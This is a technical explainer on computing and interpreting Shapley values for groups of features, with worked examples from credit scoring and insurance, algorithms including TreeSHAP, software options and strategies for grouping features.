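| Late | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| Owed | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Summed value | 4/3 | 7/6 |
| Group value | 1 | 1 |

In the paper, the summed value of "late" and "owed" falls from 1.33 to 1.16, even though the borrower has more late payments and owes just as much. The value of "late" rises by 1/6, which seems reasonable, but the value of "owed" falls by 1/3 because the amount overdue is no longer needed to outweigh the credit score. The summed value from Integrated Gradients, the straight-line method, also falls, from 2.00 to 1.50.

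The group value avoids this because it never uses the output for "late" and "score" without "owed". Chen and colleagues prove that the group value can't fall in this way for any model whose output never decreases as the feature rises. When the group is present, raising the feature can only raise the output or leave it the same. When the group is absent, the feature stays at its baseline value, so the output doesn't change. Every marginal contribution of the group therefore rises or stays the same.

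A similar problem can occur when late payments become more serious. In another example, the model gives a weight of 5 to payments less than three months late and 10 to those more than three months late. A borrower has three of each. If the first three also become more than three months late, the summed value falls from about 1.25 to 1.00, while the group value stays at about 1.00.

These are small models with outputs close to 0 or 1, so Chen and colleagues also looked for the problem in the public credit dataset with three columns for late payments. They trained a neural network whose design ensured that more late payments, or more serious ones, could not lower the predicted risk. The network had an AUC of about 85%. They put the three late-payment columns in one group and used a baseline of zero for every feature.

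The borrower in their example had two payments at least 90 days late, two that were 60–89 days late and five that were 30–59 days late. They then moved one payment from the 30–59 day category to the 60–89 day category. The separate values changed as expected, rising for the 60–89 day category and falling for the 30–59 day category. But the summed value for late payments fell with both Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients, while the group value did not.

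The set-up is slightly inconsistent, because Chen and colleagues say that they replaced counts above four with four, but this borrower has a count of five. If the model received four instead, the second record had just one more late payment than the first, and the summed value should not have fallen in that case either.

The example concerns one borrower, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. The problem would still be serious for a lender that has to explain its decisions, because a customer whose payments became later could receive a notice in which late payments were a smaller part of the reason.

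### The case for adding up

An analyst who already has the separate Shapley values can add them up without running the model again. Jullum and colleagues object that summing takes longer because it requires a Shapley value for every feature. That is true if the separate values haven't been computed yet, but for decision trees and some other models, algorithms can compute them quickly.

The summed value for a group also doesn't depend on how the other features are grouped. In the worked example, c gets 8 whether or not a and b are grouped together, so two analysts who choose different partitions will get the same value for any group that appears in both. A report can show one number for debts, for example, and let the reader expand it into separate values that add up to that number.

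In *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas write that they know of no general way to calculate group values from separate values, or the reverse. Two comparisons with the worked example show that no such method can exist. The model 10 + 9a + 7b + 8c has the same separate values as the worked example, but it has no interactions, so {a, b} gets 16 as a group instead of 14. The earlier model that ignored b has the same group values as the worked example but different separate values.

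Jullum and colleagues also argue that summed values are generally not proper Shapley values, by which they mean that a sum isn't the group's Shapley value in the game between groups. This is correct, but each number in the sum is a proper Shapley value in the game between features. The objection matters only if we have already decided that the groups should be the players.

### The axiom that separates them

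Game theorists have studied the same choice for people and organisations. In *Union Values for Games with Coalition Structure*, van den Brink and Dietz (2014) consider games in which several players can represent one decision-maker. They define two ways to assign each decision-maker a payoff. The union-Shapley value treats the decision-maker's players as one unit, so it is the group value. The player-Shapley value adds up the payoffs of the individual players, so it is the summed value.

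They characterise each rule by a list of axioms, and the two lists differ in only one. An earlier version of their paper, *Multi-Player Agents in Cooperative TU-Games* (2012), describes the two competing axioms:

- Player collusion neutrality: if two players of the same decision-maker collude, the decision-maker's payoff doesn't change. The group value has this property.
- Agent collusion neutrality: if two decision-makers collude, the sum of their payoffs doesn't change. The summed value has this property.

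The worked example shows that neither rule has both properties. Suppose a and b are in the same group and one switch now controls both. The group value is still 14, but the summed value falls from 16 to 14 because a and b are now one player instead of two. If a and b instead start as separate groups and then merge, their summed value stays at 16, but the total of their group values falls from 16 to 14.

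Merging can also increase the total. The parliament from the first section has one party of 35 seats and five parties of 13. The Shapley values of two small parties add up to 4/15, but if those two merge into one party of 26, its value is 3/10. *Collusion properties of values* shows that in other weighted voting games, two players lose power by letting one act for both.

Kępczyński and Skibski found axioms that distinguish summing the players' values in a group from merging the group into one player while all the other players stay separate. Among measures that give a single player its Shapley value and meet several standard requirements, only the sum satisfies an axiom called Group Proportionality, and only the merged value satisfies one called Dummy Coalition.

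They are not satisfied with either method. In their earlier example, A and B together produce one unit of a good, and C and D produce another. Summing and merging both give a value of 1 to the pair A and B and to the pair A and C. But removing A and B destroys one unit, while removing A and C destroys both, and neither method shows this difference.

Summing can also give a nonzero value to a group that never changes the output. Suppose a shop's model gives a discount of 1 if a customer makes a purchase with an unexpired coupon, and 0 otherwise. The explained customer makes a purchase with an expired coupon, and the baseline customer has no purchase, no coupon and no expiry. Neither gets a discount. The values are 1/6 for having a coupon, −1/3 for its expiry and 1/6 for the purchase, so the two coupon features sum to −1/6. When they are treated as one group, the group and the purchase each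 get 0.

Van den Brink and Dietz apply their two rules to airport games, in which aircraft share the cost of a runway. Suppose a runway costs 1 no matter which flights use it, and one airline has nine flights while another has one. Summing the flights' Shapley values charges the airlines 9/10 and 1/10, while treating each airline as one player charges them 1/2 each. Most people would probably prefer the first division, because a flight is a real unit of use.

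A dataset's columns are often less meaningful units than the groups they form. If a bank records late payments in nine columns instead of three, the borrower hasn't missed any more payments, so there is little reason for late payments to explain more or less of the prediction. A group value is the better choice here. Summing the features' values makes more sense when each feature is meaningful by itself and the group is only a convenient label.

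## How are group values computed?

A group's value is a sum over sets of groups, so with a few groups we can compute it exactly by running the model on every hybrid input. With dozens of groups there are too many hybrid inputs, so we usually have to estimate the values from a sample. For decision trees, though, we can compute exact values quickly even with many groups.

### Running the model on every set of groups

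This procedure works for any model that returns a number. It needs the input x being explained, one or more baselines, and a list that gives each feature's group.

1. List all 2ᵐ sets of groups, including the empty set and the full set.
2. For each set A and each baseline z, build the hybrid input that takes the features of the groups in A from x and all other features from z.
3. Run the model on every hybrid input.
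4. For each set A, average the outputs over the baselines. This average is w(A).
5. For each group j, go through the sets A that don't contain j. Multiply each difference w(A ∪ {j}) − w(A) by W(|A|, m), and add up the results.

For the conditional game, an estimate of the conditional average replaces steps 2 to 4.

Six groups have 64 sets, so 100 baselines give 6,400 hybrid inputs. When all six groups are present, the hybrid input is x whatever the baseline, so we need only 6,301 model calls. At a thousand calls per second, that takes about six seconds. A second explained input needs 6,201 calls, because we already have the outputs at the 100 baselines. The same 64 worths give the values of all six groups, using these weights:

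| Groups already present | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of such sets | 1 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Weight of each set | 1/6 | 1/30 | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1/30 | 1/6 |

The six values should add up to h(x) minus the average output at the baselines. If they don't, a feature may be missing from the list of groups. But this check can't reveal a feature in the wrong group, since the values add up correctly for any partition.

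The amount of computation is proportional to the number of baselines, so the documentation of the SHAP package suggests replacing a large dataset with a single reference value or with cluster centres from the k-means algorithm. Cluster centres are a poor choice for one-hot columns because each centre combines several rows and may describe a car with no colour or with fractions of two colours. Seldon's *KernelSHAP*, a guide to the Python library Alibi, describes a safer default. If the user specifies groups or categories and asks for a smaller dataset, Alibi draws a random sample of real rows instead of clustering them.

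With 20 groups and 100 baselines, the procedure needs about 105 million model calls, which would take 29 hours at a thousand calls per second.

### Sampling the order of the groups

Since a group's value is an average over orders of arrival, we can estimate it from randomly sampled orders. For each sampled order, we draw a baseline and switch its features to their values in x, one group at a time in that order, recording how much the output changes at each switch. A group's estimated value is its average change over all the sampled orders.

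Each order gives one marginal contribution for each group. With 20 groups and a new baseline for each order, 1,000 orders take 20,001 model calls, or about 20 seconds instead of 29 hours. The contributions in each order add up to h(x) − h(z), so the estimates add up to h(x) minus the average output at the sampled baselines.

The typical error of an estimate is the standard deviation of the group's changes divided by the square root of the number of orders. If the standard deviation is 2, 1,000 orders give an error of about 0.06, and 4,000 orders halve it.

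Jullum and colleagues argue that sampling coalitions barely raises the number of features one can handle, because the sample must grow exponentially to stay accurate. That seems too pessimistic when one samples random orders of the players. The number of orders needed for a given error depends on how much a player's contribution varies between orders, and the computation for each order grows only in proportion to the number of players. Sampling still works poorly when hundreds of players each have a tiny value, because an error of 0.06 is then too large.

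We can often reduce the error by using each order both forwards and backwards. To see why, consider how often w(A) appears in the Shapley formula for group j. Its weight is W(|A| − 1, m) if A contains j, and −W(|A|, m) if it doesn't. Since W(k, m) = W(m − 1 − k, m), a set and its complement have equal weights with opposite signs, and we can write the formula as

φⱼ(w) = Σ W(|A| − 1, m) · [w(A) − w(M \ A)], summed over every set A that contains j,

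where M \ A is the set of groups that are not in A. For the group {a, b} in the worked example, this gives 1/2 · (18 − 14) + 1/2 · (34 − 10) = 14.

The values depend only on the differences between complementary sets of groups. An order and its reverse together give these differences, because the reversed order passes through the complements of the sets in the original. If no interaction involves more than two groups, one order and its reverse give the exact values for a given baseline, because each group in any pair comes before the other exactly once.

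### Fitting a regression

Kernel SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, estimates Shapley values with a weighted linear regression. For groups, the regression table has one row for each set A and one column for each group. An entry is 1 if the group is in A and 0 otherwise. The regression predicts w(A) − w(∅) from these columns, and its coefficients are the group values.

The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

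Σ π(A) · [w(A) − w(∅) − Σ φⱼ]²,

where the inner sum runs over the groups j in A. The weight of a row is

π(A) = (m − 1) / (C(m, |A|) · |A| · (m − |A|)),

where C(m, |A|) is the number of sets with as many groups as A. For the empty and full sets, this formula divides by zero, so the regression has to match their worths exactly. That forces the coefficients to add up to w(M) − w(∅).

In the worked example, only two rows remain after we set aside the empty and full sets. The group {a, b} alone raises the output by 8, {c} alone raises it by 4, and the two rows have equal weights. We therefore need the two numbers that add up to 24 and have the smallest total squared distance from 8 and 4. Adding 6 to each gives 14 and 10, which are the group values.

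When the table contains every set, the coefficients are the exact Shapley values, so the regression has no advantage over the ordinary formula. It is meant to give good estimates from a sample of sets. With six groups, the weight is 1/6 for a set of one or five groups, 1/24 for two or four, and 1/36 for three. Kernel SHAP draws sets in proportion to these weights, so it draws very small and very large sets more often. Seldon explains that these sets contain most of the information about a single player's effect.

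By default, SHAP and Alibi evaluate up to 2,048 sets of groups, plus two more for each group. Eleven groups have 2,046 sets besides the empty and full ones, so the default covers all of them and there is no sampling error. With twelve groups there are 4,094, so SHAP and Alibi evaluate only a sample.

Since version 0.47.0, SHAP's Kernel SHAP function selects ten players by default and leaves the rest out of the regression. With 15 groups, at least five would get a value of zero regardless of their effect. An analyst with more than ten groups should turn this selection off using the l1_reg option.

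By default, *shapr*, the package for conditional Shapley values, evaluates every set of groups for up to five groups, because estimating the uncertainty would usually take longer. With six or more groups, it adds sets in rounds and stops when the standard deviation of every Shapley value is below 2% of the range of the values. According to its documentation, stopping early mainly helps with more than ten groups. For a model that runs quickly, I would evaluate every set for up to ten or twelve groups and sample only when there are more.

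### Choosing which sets to evaluate

Several recent estimators are designed to get more accuracy from each evaluation. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) describes three that improve on Kernel SHAP's regression. Leverage SHAP draws the sets with different probabilities, Regression MSR uses an ensemble of trees as part of its approximation, and OddSHAP fits a polynomial to the differences between complementary sets. All three use a sampling scheme that is fixed before any outputs are computed.

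An earlier method called ShaplEIG instead uses the outputs so far to decide which set to evaluate next. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the worth of every set and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The model predicts similar worths for sets that differ only in players with little effect. ShaplEIG then evaluates the set expected to most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values. Because it refits the Gaussian process after every evaluation, a calculation can take hours or days.

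ShapleyOG speeds this up by fitting only the differences between complementary sets, which halves the number of observations, and by refitting less often. In experiments by Rundel and colleagues, it matched ShaplEIG's accuracy with up to 1,634 times less overhead. For the same total computation time, it was more accurate on average than the estimators with fixed schemes when each evaluation took at least a tenth of a second and several thousand evaluations were enough.

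These estimators need only a function that returns the worth of a coalition, so the players can be groups. If each worth is averaged over 100 baselines and a model call takes a millisecond, computing one worth takes a tenth of a second. With 15 groups, computing all 32,768 worths would take almost an hour, while estimating from 3,000 of them would take five minutes. With ten groups, all 1,024 worths take less than two minutes, so there is little reason to estimate the Shapley values.

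### Models that multiply their groups

The structure of some models makes exact values easy to compute. Suppose an insurer's model multiplies a factor for the driver by a factor for the car. The baseline premium is 100, the explained driver doubles it and the explained car triples it, so the explained premium is 600. The driver adds 100 when switched first and 300 when switched last, so its value is the average, 200. The car's value, computed the same way, is 300.

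For models like this, Mohammadi and colleagues replace the sum over coalitions with an integral. If uⱼ is the factor by which group j multiplies the output, then

φⱼ = h(z) · (uⱼ − 1) · ∫₀¹ Π (1 − t + t · uₖ) dt,

where the product runs over all the other groups k. Suppose each of the other groups is present with probability t, independently of the rest. The expression in brackets is then the average factor for group k, and averaging over all values of t between 0 and 1 reproduces the Shapley weights. For the driver, the formula gives 100 · 1 · ∫₀¹ (1 + 2t) dt = 200.

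The product is a polynomial in t of degree m − 1. Gauss-Legendre quadrature, a standard method, integrates it exactly from its values at m/2 points, rounded up. Two groups need one point, t = 1/2, where 1 + 2t is 2. Forty groups need 20 points, although they have about a trillion coalitions.

Mohammadi and colleagues apply the method to individual features. In a survival analysis with 396,065 features, exact values took about five minutes per explanation on a graphics processor. Allowing an error of up to one millionth reduced this to 0.36 seconds. The method also works for groups, because a group's factor is the product of its features' factors. It works for regression models that predict the logarithm of the output, which are common in insurance, but not for arbitrary models.

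### Splitting a decision tree into paths

Each internal node of a decision tree tests one feature, and an input goes left if that feature is at most some threshold and right otherwise. The input eventually reaches a leaf, whose number is the tree's output. Laberge and Pequignot explain how TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values by treating each path from the root to a leaf separately, and they prove that it is correct.

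Take a path P that ends at a leaf with output ℓ. Let h_P(y) be ℓ if the input y passes every test on the path, and 0 if it fails any of them. Every input reaches exactly one leaf, so the tree's output is the sum of these functions:

h(y) = Σ h_P(y), summed over every path P.

By linearity, a feature's Shapley value for the tree is the sum of its values for the paths. Its values for several trees combine the same way the trees' outputs do. Boosted classifiers usually add their trees' outputs to get log-odds and then convert the total to a probability. In that case, the values divide a gap in log-odds rather than in probability.

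Each edge of a path represents one test result, such as "income is high". Laberge and Pequignot sort the edges into four types, depending on whether x and z pass the test:

| | z passes | z fails |
|---|---|---|
| x passes | Type F | Type X |
| x fails | Type Z | Type B |

A hybrid input takes the tested feature from either x or z, so it always passes a type F edge and always fails a type B edge. It passes a type X edge only if the feature comes from x, and a type Z edge only if the feature comes from z.

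A path with a type B edge contributes nothing, because no hybrid input can reach its leaf. For any other path, we only need to know S_X, the set of features on its type X edges, and S_Z, the set of features on its type Z edges.

A path also contributes nothing if some feature is in both S_X and S_Z, which can happen when the path tests the same feature twice. Suppose a path requires an income above 30 and at most 50, while x has an income of 60 and z has an income of 20. Only x passes the first test and only z passes the second, so no hybrid input passes both.

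### Only one coalition opens a path

Consider a path that has no edge of type B and no feature in both S_X and S_Z. We say a coalition opens the path if its hybrid input passes every test. Features outside S_X and S_Z can't affect this, so they are dummies and we can ignore them.

A coalition S of the remaining features passes the type X edges only if it contains every feature in S_X, and passes the type Z edges only if it contains no feature in S_Z. Every remaining feature is in S_X or S_Z, so S must be exactly S_X. The path's game is therefore worth ℓ for S_X and 0 for every other coalition.

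This makes the Shapley formula very short. Let p be the number of features in S_X, and n the number in S_X and S_Z together.

- A feature in S_X changes the worth only when it joins the rest of S_X. The worth then rises from 0 to ℓ, so the feature gets W(p − 1, n) · ℓ.
- A feature in S_Z changes the worth only when it joins S_X. The worth then falls from ℓ to 0, so the feature gets −W(p, n) · ℓ.
- Every other feature gets 0.

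If we calculate the weights W in advance, we can compute each of these values with a single multiplication, whereas the ordinary formula would require a sum over 2ⁿ⁻¹ coalitions.

The formulas also show why the contributions from all leaves add up to h(x) − h(z). On most paths, the positive and negative contributions cancel, because p · W(p − 1, n) equals (n − p) · W(p, n) whenever both S_X and S_Z contain features. These leaves only move credit from some features to others. If only S_X contains features, x reaches the leaf and the contributions add up to ℓ. If only S_Z contains features, z reaches the leaf and they add up to −ℓ.

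### Walking down the tree

The algorithm doesn't need to list every path and then discard the ones that contribute nothing. It starts at the root with S_X and S_Z both empty, and follows these rules at each node:

1. If x and z go the same way, follow only that branch. The other branch starts with an edge of type B.
2. If x and z go different ways and the tested feature is already in S_X, follow only x. If it is already in S_Z, follow only z.
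3. If x and z go different ways and the feature is in neither set, follow both branches. Add the feature to S_X on x's branch and to S_Z on z's branch.
4. At a leaf, add the contributions from the formulas to the features' running totals.

For several baselines, we repeat the walk for each one and average the results.

### From features to groups

To compute group values instead, Laberge and Pequignot replace each feature's number with the number of its group. S_X becomes I(S_X), the set of groups that have at least one feature in S_X, and S_Z becomes I(S_Z) in the same way. The rules for the walk stay the same, except that rule 2 depends on whether the tested feature's group is already in one of the sets. In the leaf formulas, p and n count groups instead of features.

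The proof changes very little. Suppose a path has a type X edge for one feature of group j and a type Z edge for another feature of the same group. No set of groups A can open this path, because A would have to both include and exclude j. The path therefore contributes nothing, even though a coalition of separate features might open it.

If I(S_X) and I(S_Z) share no groups, a set of groups opens the path only if it contains every group in I(S_X) and none in I(S_Z). All other groups are dummies, so once we remove them, I(S_X) is again the only set that opens the path. The leaf formulas follow as before.

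We can check this with the earlier tree for car colour and income, where x has a red car and a high income, and z has a blue car and a low income.

At the root, which tests the red column, x and z go different ways, so the algorithm follows both branches. On x's branch, colour is now in I(S_X). The next test is income, where x and z separate again, so the algorithm reaches two leaves:

- Leaf 8 needs colour and income from x. Each group gets W(1, 2) · 8 = 4.
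- Leaf 4 needs colour from x and income from z. Colour gets W(0, 2) · 4 = 2, and income gets −W(1, 2) · 4 = −2.

On z's branch from the root, colour is in I(S_Z). The next test is the blue column, where x and z go different ways. Since that column also belongs to the colour group, the algorithm follows only z:

- Leaf 2 needs colour from z. Colour gets −W(0, 1) · 2 = −2.

The algorithm never visits the two leaves for green cars, which need the colour group from both inputs. If the columns are separate players, the same leaves do contribute:

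| Leaf | From x | From z | Red | Blue | Income | Colour (grouped) | Income (grouped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | red, income | | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | red | income | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| 2 | | red, blue | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 12 | blue, income | red | −4 | 2 | 2 | skipped | skipped |
| 0 | blue | red, income | 0 | 0 | 0 | skipped | skipped |
| Total | | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

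The totals match the values from enumeration in both cases. The entries for the leaf with output 12 sum to zero across the three columns, but the leaf moves 2 from colour to income. This shift accounts for the whole difference between the summed value of 2 and the group value of 4.

### How long the tree algorithm takes

For separate features, Laberge and Pequignot's version takes time proportional to

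|I| + |L| · d,

where |I| is the number of internal nodes, |L| is the number of leaves and d is the number of features. For groups, m replaces d. The SHAP package uses a faster version for separate features, which passes totals back up the tree instead of updating every feature at every leaf. Its running time is proportional to the number of nodes. Laberge and Pequignot chose the slower version because it also works for other quantities, such as interactions between pairs of features.

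The algorithm visits a leaf only if at least one hybrid input reaches it. Grouping can therefore reduce the number of visited leaves but never increase it, and the algorithm visits at most 2ᵐ leaves.

For a tree with 256 leaves, each reached after eight tests, and 20 groups, enumeration runs more than a million hybrid inputs through eight tests each, or about 8.4 million tests. The tree algorithm visits at most 255 internal nodes and makes at most eight updates at each of the 256 leaves, or about 2,300 steps in total. With five groups, the tree algorithm saves much less, because enumeration needs only 32 hybrid inputs for each baseline and the tree algorithm may still visit up to 32 leaves.

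*Interpretation with baseline shapley value for feature groups on tree models* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a similar algorithm, BGShapTree, that computes a different value. It treats one group as a single player and leaves all other features separate. BGShapTree also adds up contributions from leaves, and its running time for one group is proportional to the number of leaves times the number of features. However, running it once for each group in a partition generally gives results that don't add up to the output gap. Suppose the output rises from 0 to 1 only when a, b, c and d all come from x. BGShapTree gives 1/3 to the group {a, b}, because {a, b}, c and d count as three players, and likewise gives 1/3 to {c, d}. The group values, which treat both groups as single players, are 1/2 each.

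### Which software accepts groups?

*shapr* has the simplest interface. The user passes a named list of groups to the "group" argument of its main function. In one example from its documentation, a model predicts ozone levels from temperature, month, wind and solar radiation. Temperature and month form one group, wind and solar radiation form the other, and the package evaluates all four subsets of these two groups. For the first day, it starts from an average of 43.1 and assigns −29.0 to temperature and month and 14.1 to wind and solar radiation, which add up to the prediction of about 28.2.

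shaprpy, the Python version of *shapr*, requires R. It has all the core functions of the original except parallel computation and explanations of time series forecasts. In both versions, the "independence" option gives the marginal game instead of the conditional one.

Alibi computes marginal values for groups with Kernel SHAP. Seldon's guide gives an example with marital status, age, income and education, where marital status and education each take up two one-hot columns. The user passes the list [[0, 1], [2], [3], [4, 5]], which contains the column numbers for each group. Alibi's "summarise_result" option instead computes a value for every column and adds up the values in each group. The guide presents this as a slower alternative to grouping, without a warning that the sums can differ from the group values.

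SHAP's Kernel SHAP function has no documented argument for groups. It accepts data in the DenseData format, and the source code in Snyk's *How to use the shap.common.DenseData function in shap* shows that this format stores groups. Relying on it to compute group values seems risky because the documentation doesn't cover this use. SHAP can also arrange features in a hierarchy of clusters, but according to its documentation, this gives Owen values instead of group values.

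The shapiq package's built-in tools for replacing absent features treat each feature as a player, but its estimators don't require a model. shapiq's *Examples & Tutorials* run Kernel SHAP, permutation sampling and other methods on an artificial game with eight players. An analyst can therefore write the group game as a function and pass it to any of these estimators.

A similar trick works with any package that can explain an arbitrary function. The analyst writes a new function g whose inputs are m switches, one for each group. In Python, it could look like this:

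```python
def g(switches):
    outputs = []
    for s in switches:
        hybrid = baselines.copy()
        present = s[group_of] == 1
        hybrid[:, present] = x[present]
        outputs.append(model(hybrid).mean())
    return np.array(outputs)
```

"group_of" is an array with the group number of each feature, starting from 0. The function builds the hybrid inputs for each row of switches and averages the model's outputs over the baselines. The analyst then uses the package to explain g with all switches at 1, against a single baseline with all switches at 0. The package treats each switch as a feature, so the Shapley values it returns are the group values.

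Seldon also describes an even simpler method for one-hot columns. The analyst combines the encoding step and the model into one function that takes the original categories as input. Each categorical variable is then a single feature, so the package never creates an input describing a car with two colours.

Exact group values for trees have less software support. Laberge and Pequignot provide their algorithm in C++ with a Python interface, but they intended it for teaching and didn't try to match the speed of the SHAP package. In *Feature proposal*, OlivierBinette offered to add group values to the tree library XGBoost through an optional list that assigns each feature to a group. The proposal calls this a simple change to TreeSHAP, which is consistent with Laberge and Pequignot's proof, but it had no linked code as of December 2025.

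## How should the features be grouped?

All these methods need a list of groups, and the values depend on that list. In the worked example, splitting the group {a, b} into two players lowers the value of c from 10 to 8, although nothing about c has changed.

### Changing a value by regrouping other features

The groups involved in an interaction share its dividend equally. If we split a group and the interaction includes features from both pieces, every other group involved gets a smaller share. Regrouping can therefore change another group's value only through interactions of at least three features.

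The choice of groups can greatly change a feature's attribution. Suppose a model raises an applicant's score by 60 only if ten features all come from x, and one of them is the applicant's postcode. If the other nine form one group, the postcode gets 30. If they form two groups, it gets 20, and if they are all separate, it gets 6. A lender that wanted the postcode to look unimportant could keep all the features separate, without changing the model.

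Another way to hide a factor is to put it in a group with something that offsets it. If gender raises a score by 5 and occupation lowers it by 5, a group called "personal information" could get a value of zero. Some lenders may be tempted to do this because, as Hwang and colleagues note, a high value for a feature such as age or race may raise ethical or legal concerns.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, study a similar problem in payments for training data, where each player is a group of training examples. They call it a "shell company attack" when an owner divides a dataset among several subsidiaries. In their experiment, a group's value fell when the other data was split up, even though the group's own data stayed the same. They prove that splitting a group raises its expected total value if all the examples come from the same distribution and the average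 benefit of more data meets a condition that often holds when learning levels off.

Lee and colleagues also prove that only the summed value satisfies their versions of the four Shapley properties and keeps a group's value the same however the others are grouped, so they recommend summing. For features, though, this replaces one way to manipulate the value with another, because a lender can change the sum by recording the same late payments in different columns.

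A simple safeguard is to fix the partition before computing any values and use it for every applicant. Sensitive features can have groups of their own. Jullum and colleagues suggest doing this for any feature of particular interest and grouping the rest as usual.

Reporting more than one partition also helps. Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping and that several explanations of the same prediction may be informative. The extra partitions can take almost no extra computation, because merging groups requires no new model outputs. With six groups, the 64 worths are enough to compute the Shapley values for all 203 partitions that keep those groups whole.

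### Grouping by meaning or source

The most common approach is to group features that describe the same thing. For a model that predicts whether a customer will buy an item, Jullum and colleagues suggest groups for the customer's details, past purchases, the date and time, and the price. An explanation might then show that the time, a Friday night, lowered the predicted chance of a purchase. Another option is to group features by source. Naudot and colleagues group fraud signals by channel of evidence, and a company that derives hundreds of features from five databases could use one group per database.

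If there are too many features to sort by hand, published classifications can help. In their workshop paper, Jullum and colleagues explain a model that detects inflammatory bowel disease from gene activity. The data cover 127 patients and 22,283 genes, and they used 50 published gene sets to group the genes. The model, trained on 100 patients, used genes from 23 of the sets. They then used 5,000 combinations of these 23 groups, which contained 4,834 genes, to estimate the groups' Shapley values. Gene sets can overlap, so an analyst may have to assign each shared gene to a single set to form a partition.

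Groups based on meaning are easy to understand, and the analyst can match them to the question. Jullum and colleagues recommend this approach in practice. Its main weakness is that reasonable people can disagree about which group a feature belongs in. For example, the distance someone drives to work could count as personal information or as information about how they use their car. The groups may also be strongly related to each other, in which case the marginal and conditional games can give different values.

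### The car insurance study

Jullum and colleagues demonstrate grouping by meaning on a public dataset of 10,302 car insurance records. They give the number of features as 23, but their three groups list only 21:

- Personal information (13 features): age, gender, education, income, job category, years in the job, home value, marital status, single parenthood, children at home, children who drive, distance to work, and whether the driver lives in a city.
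- Track record (4 features): claims in the past five years, points on the driving record, whether the driver lost their licence in the past seven years, and time as a customer.
- Car information (4 features): the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

After filling in missing values for five variables, they trained a random forest of 500 trees to predict whether a customer had a claim. Its average AUC in tenfold cross-validation was 0.815. The average predicted probability of a claim was 0.273, so each driver's three values divide the difference between that driver's prediction and 0.273. They used the conditional game, and explained the predictions for four drivers:

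- A single mother of four, two of whom drive, has an SUV and travels 27 miles to work. She has one recent claim and three points. Personal information raised her predicted probability the most.
- A 37-year-old father of two, one of whom drives, has one recent claim and ten points, and has lost his licence in the past seven years. His track record raised his probability significantly.
- A 60-year-old married doctor with no children at home drives a red sports car and has three recent claims. Personal information lowered his probability, while his track record and, to a lesser extent, his car raised it.
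- A 50-year-old woman with a PhD and no children at home drives a minivan 42 miles to work. She has no previous claims and has never lost her licence. All three groups lowered her probability.

These results sound sensible, but the study doesn't test whether the explanations are right. It has no known correct values to compare them with, and four plausible explanations are weak evidence. Jullum and colleagues say in the workshop paper that their examples are only illustrations.

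The group values also don't fully support the stories. The researchers find the first driver's result unsurprising, given her long journey to work and two young drivers. But the fourth driver travels 15 miles further, yet personal information lowered her probability. A single value for 13 features can't show whether the journey mattered in either case. The value for the doctor's car is also ambiguous, because in the conditional game a red sports car can get credit for what it reveals about its driver.

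### Grouping by encoding

Some features have to be grouped because of how they are encoded. One-hot columns for the same categorical variable are the clearest case, since replacing them separately creates impossible inputs.

In their study of finance, Chen and colleagues extend this rule to features that describe the same characteristic in the same unit. If there are several reasonable ways to record these features, they recommend grouping them. The group's value stays the same under any reversible recoding. They also group a ratio with the features used to calculate it. A count of late payments and an annual income have different units, so they can stay separate.

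Applying these rules to the ten features of the public credit dataset gives six groups. The three counts of late payments form one group. Monthly income is grouped with the ratio of monthly payments to income, and the number of open loans is grouped with the number of mortgages. Card balances as a share of credit limits, the number of dependants and age each form their own group.

This criterion requires little judgement about what the reader wants to know, but ratios can make the groups too large. Suppose a model uses total debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. The criterion puts all three in one group, so the lender can no longer compare the effects of debt and income. If the model also uses savings and the ratio of savings to income, the criterion puts those in the same group too.

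One solution is to explain a function that takes debt and income as inputs, calculates their ratio and then runs the model. A hybrid input with income from x and debt from z then always has a matching ratio, so debt and income can be separate players.

### Grouping by statistical dependence

We can also use the data to choose the groups, by putting features together if knowing one helps to predict another. Correlation is a poor guide because it mainly detects straight-line relationships. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1 and t = s², then s determines t exactly, but their correlation is zero.

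Miroshnikov and colleagues instead use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), in four steps:

1. For each pair of features, draw a grid over their scatter plot. Calculate the mutual information between columns and rows, which measures how much knowing a point's column reduces the uncertainty about its row. Divide this by the logarithm of the number of columns or rows, whichever is smaller. The MIC is the highest result over all the grids. It lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the two features are independent.
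2. Define the dissimilarity of two features as 1 − MIC.
3. Start with each feature in its own cluster. Merge the two clusters with the lowest average dissimilarity between their features, and repeat until only one cluster is left.
4. Choose a threshold and undo every merge above it. The remaining clusters are the groups.

For s and t, we can use a grid with three columns, divided at s = −1/2 and s = 1/2, and two rows, divided at t = 1/4. Half of the points are in each row, and a point's column determines its row. The mutual information is therefore log 2, and dividing by log 2 gives an MIC of 1. With real data, we have to limit the number of cells, because a grid fine enough to give each point its own cell would make any two features look dependent.

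Miroshnikov and colleagues compared MIC with correlation using 10,000 samples of seven artificial variables, with a threshold of 0.7 for both. In the table, θ is a random angle:

| Variable | Formula | Group using MIC | Group using correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₀ | random between −4π and 4π | 1 | 1 |
| X₁ | X₀² + noise | 1 | 2 |
| X₂ | sin(X₀) + noise | 1 | 3 |
| X₃ | X₀/2 + noise | 1 | 1 |
| X₄ | random between 0 and 10 | 2 | 4 |
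| X₅ | 2 cos(θ) + noise | 3 | 5 |
| X₆ | 2 sin(θ) + noise | 3 | 6 |

MIC recovers the three independent groups, while correlation finds only the straight-line relationship between X₀ and X₃. However, the researchers knew the correct groups and used the tree of merges to help choose the threshold. With real data, nobody knows the correct groups, and a different threshold can give a different partition.

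The main reason to group features by dependence is that the marginal and conditional games are the same if the groups are independent. But MIC measures dependence between only two features at a time, so it can't guarantee that the groups are independent. In the earlier coin-toss example, every pair has an MIC of zero, although the three features are not jointly independent.

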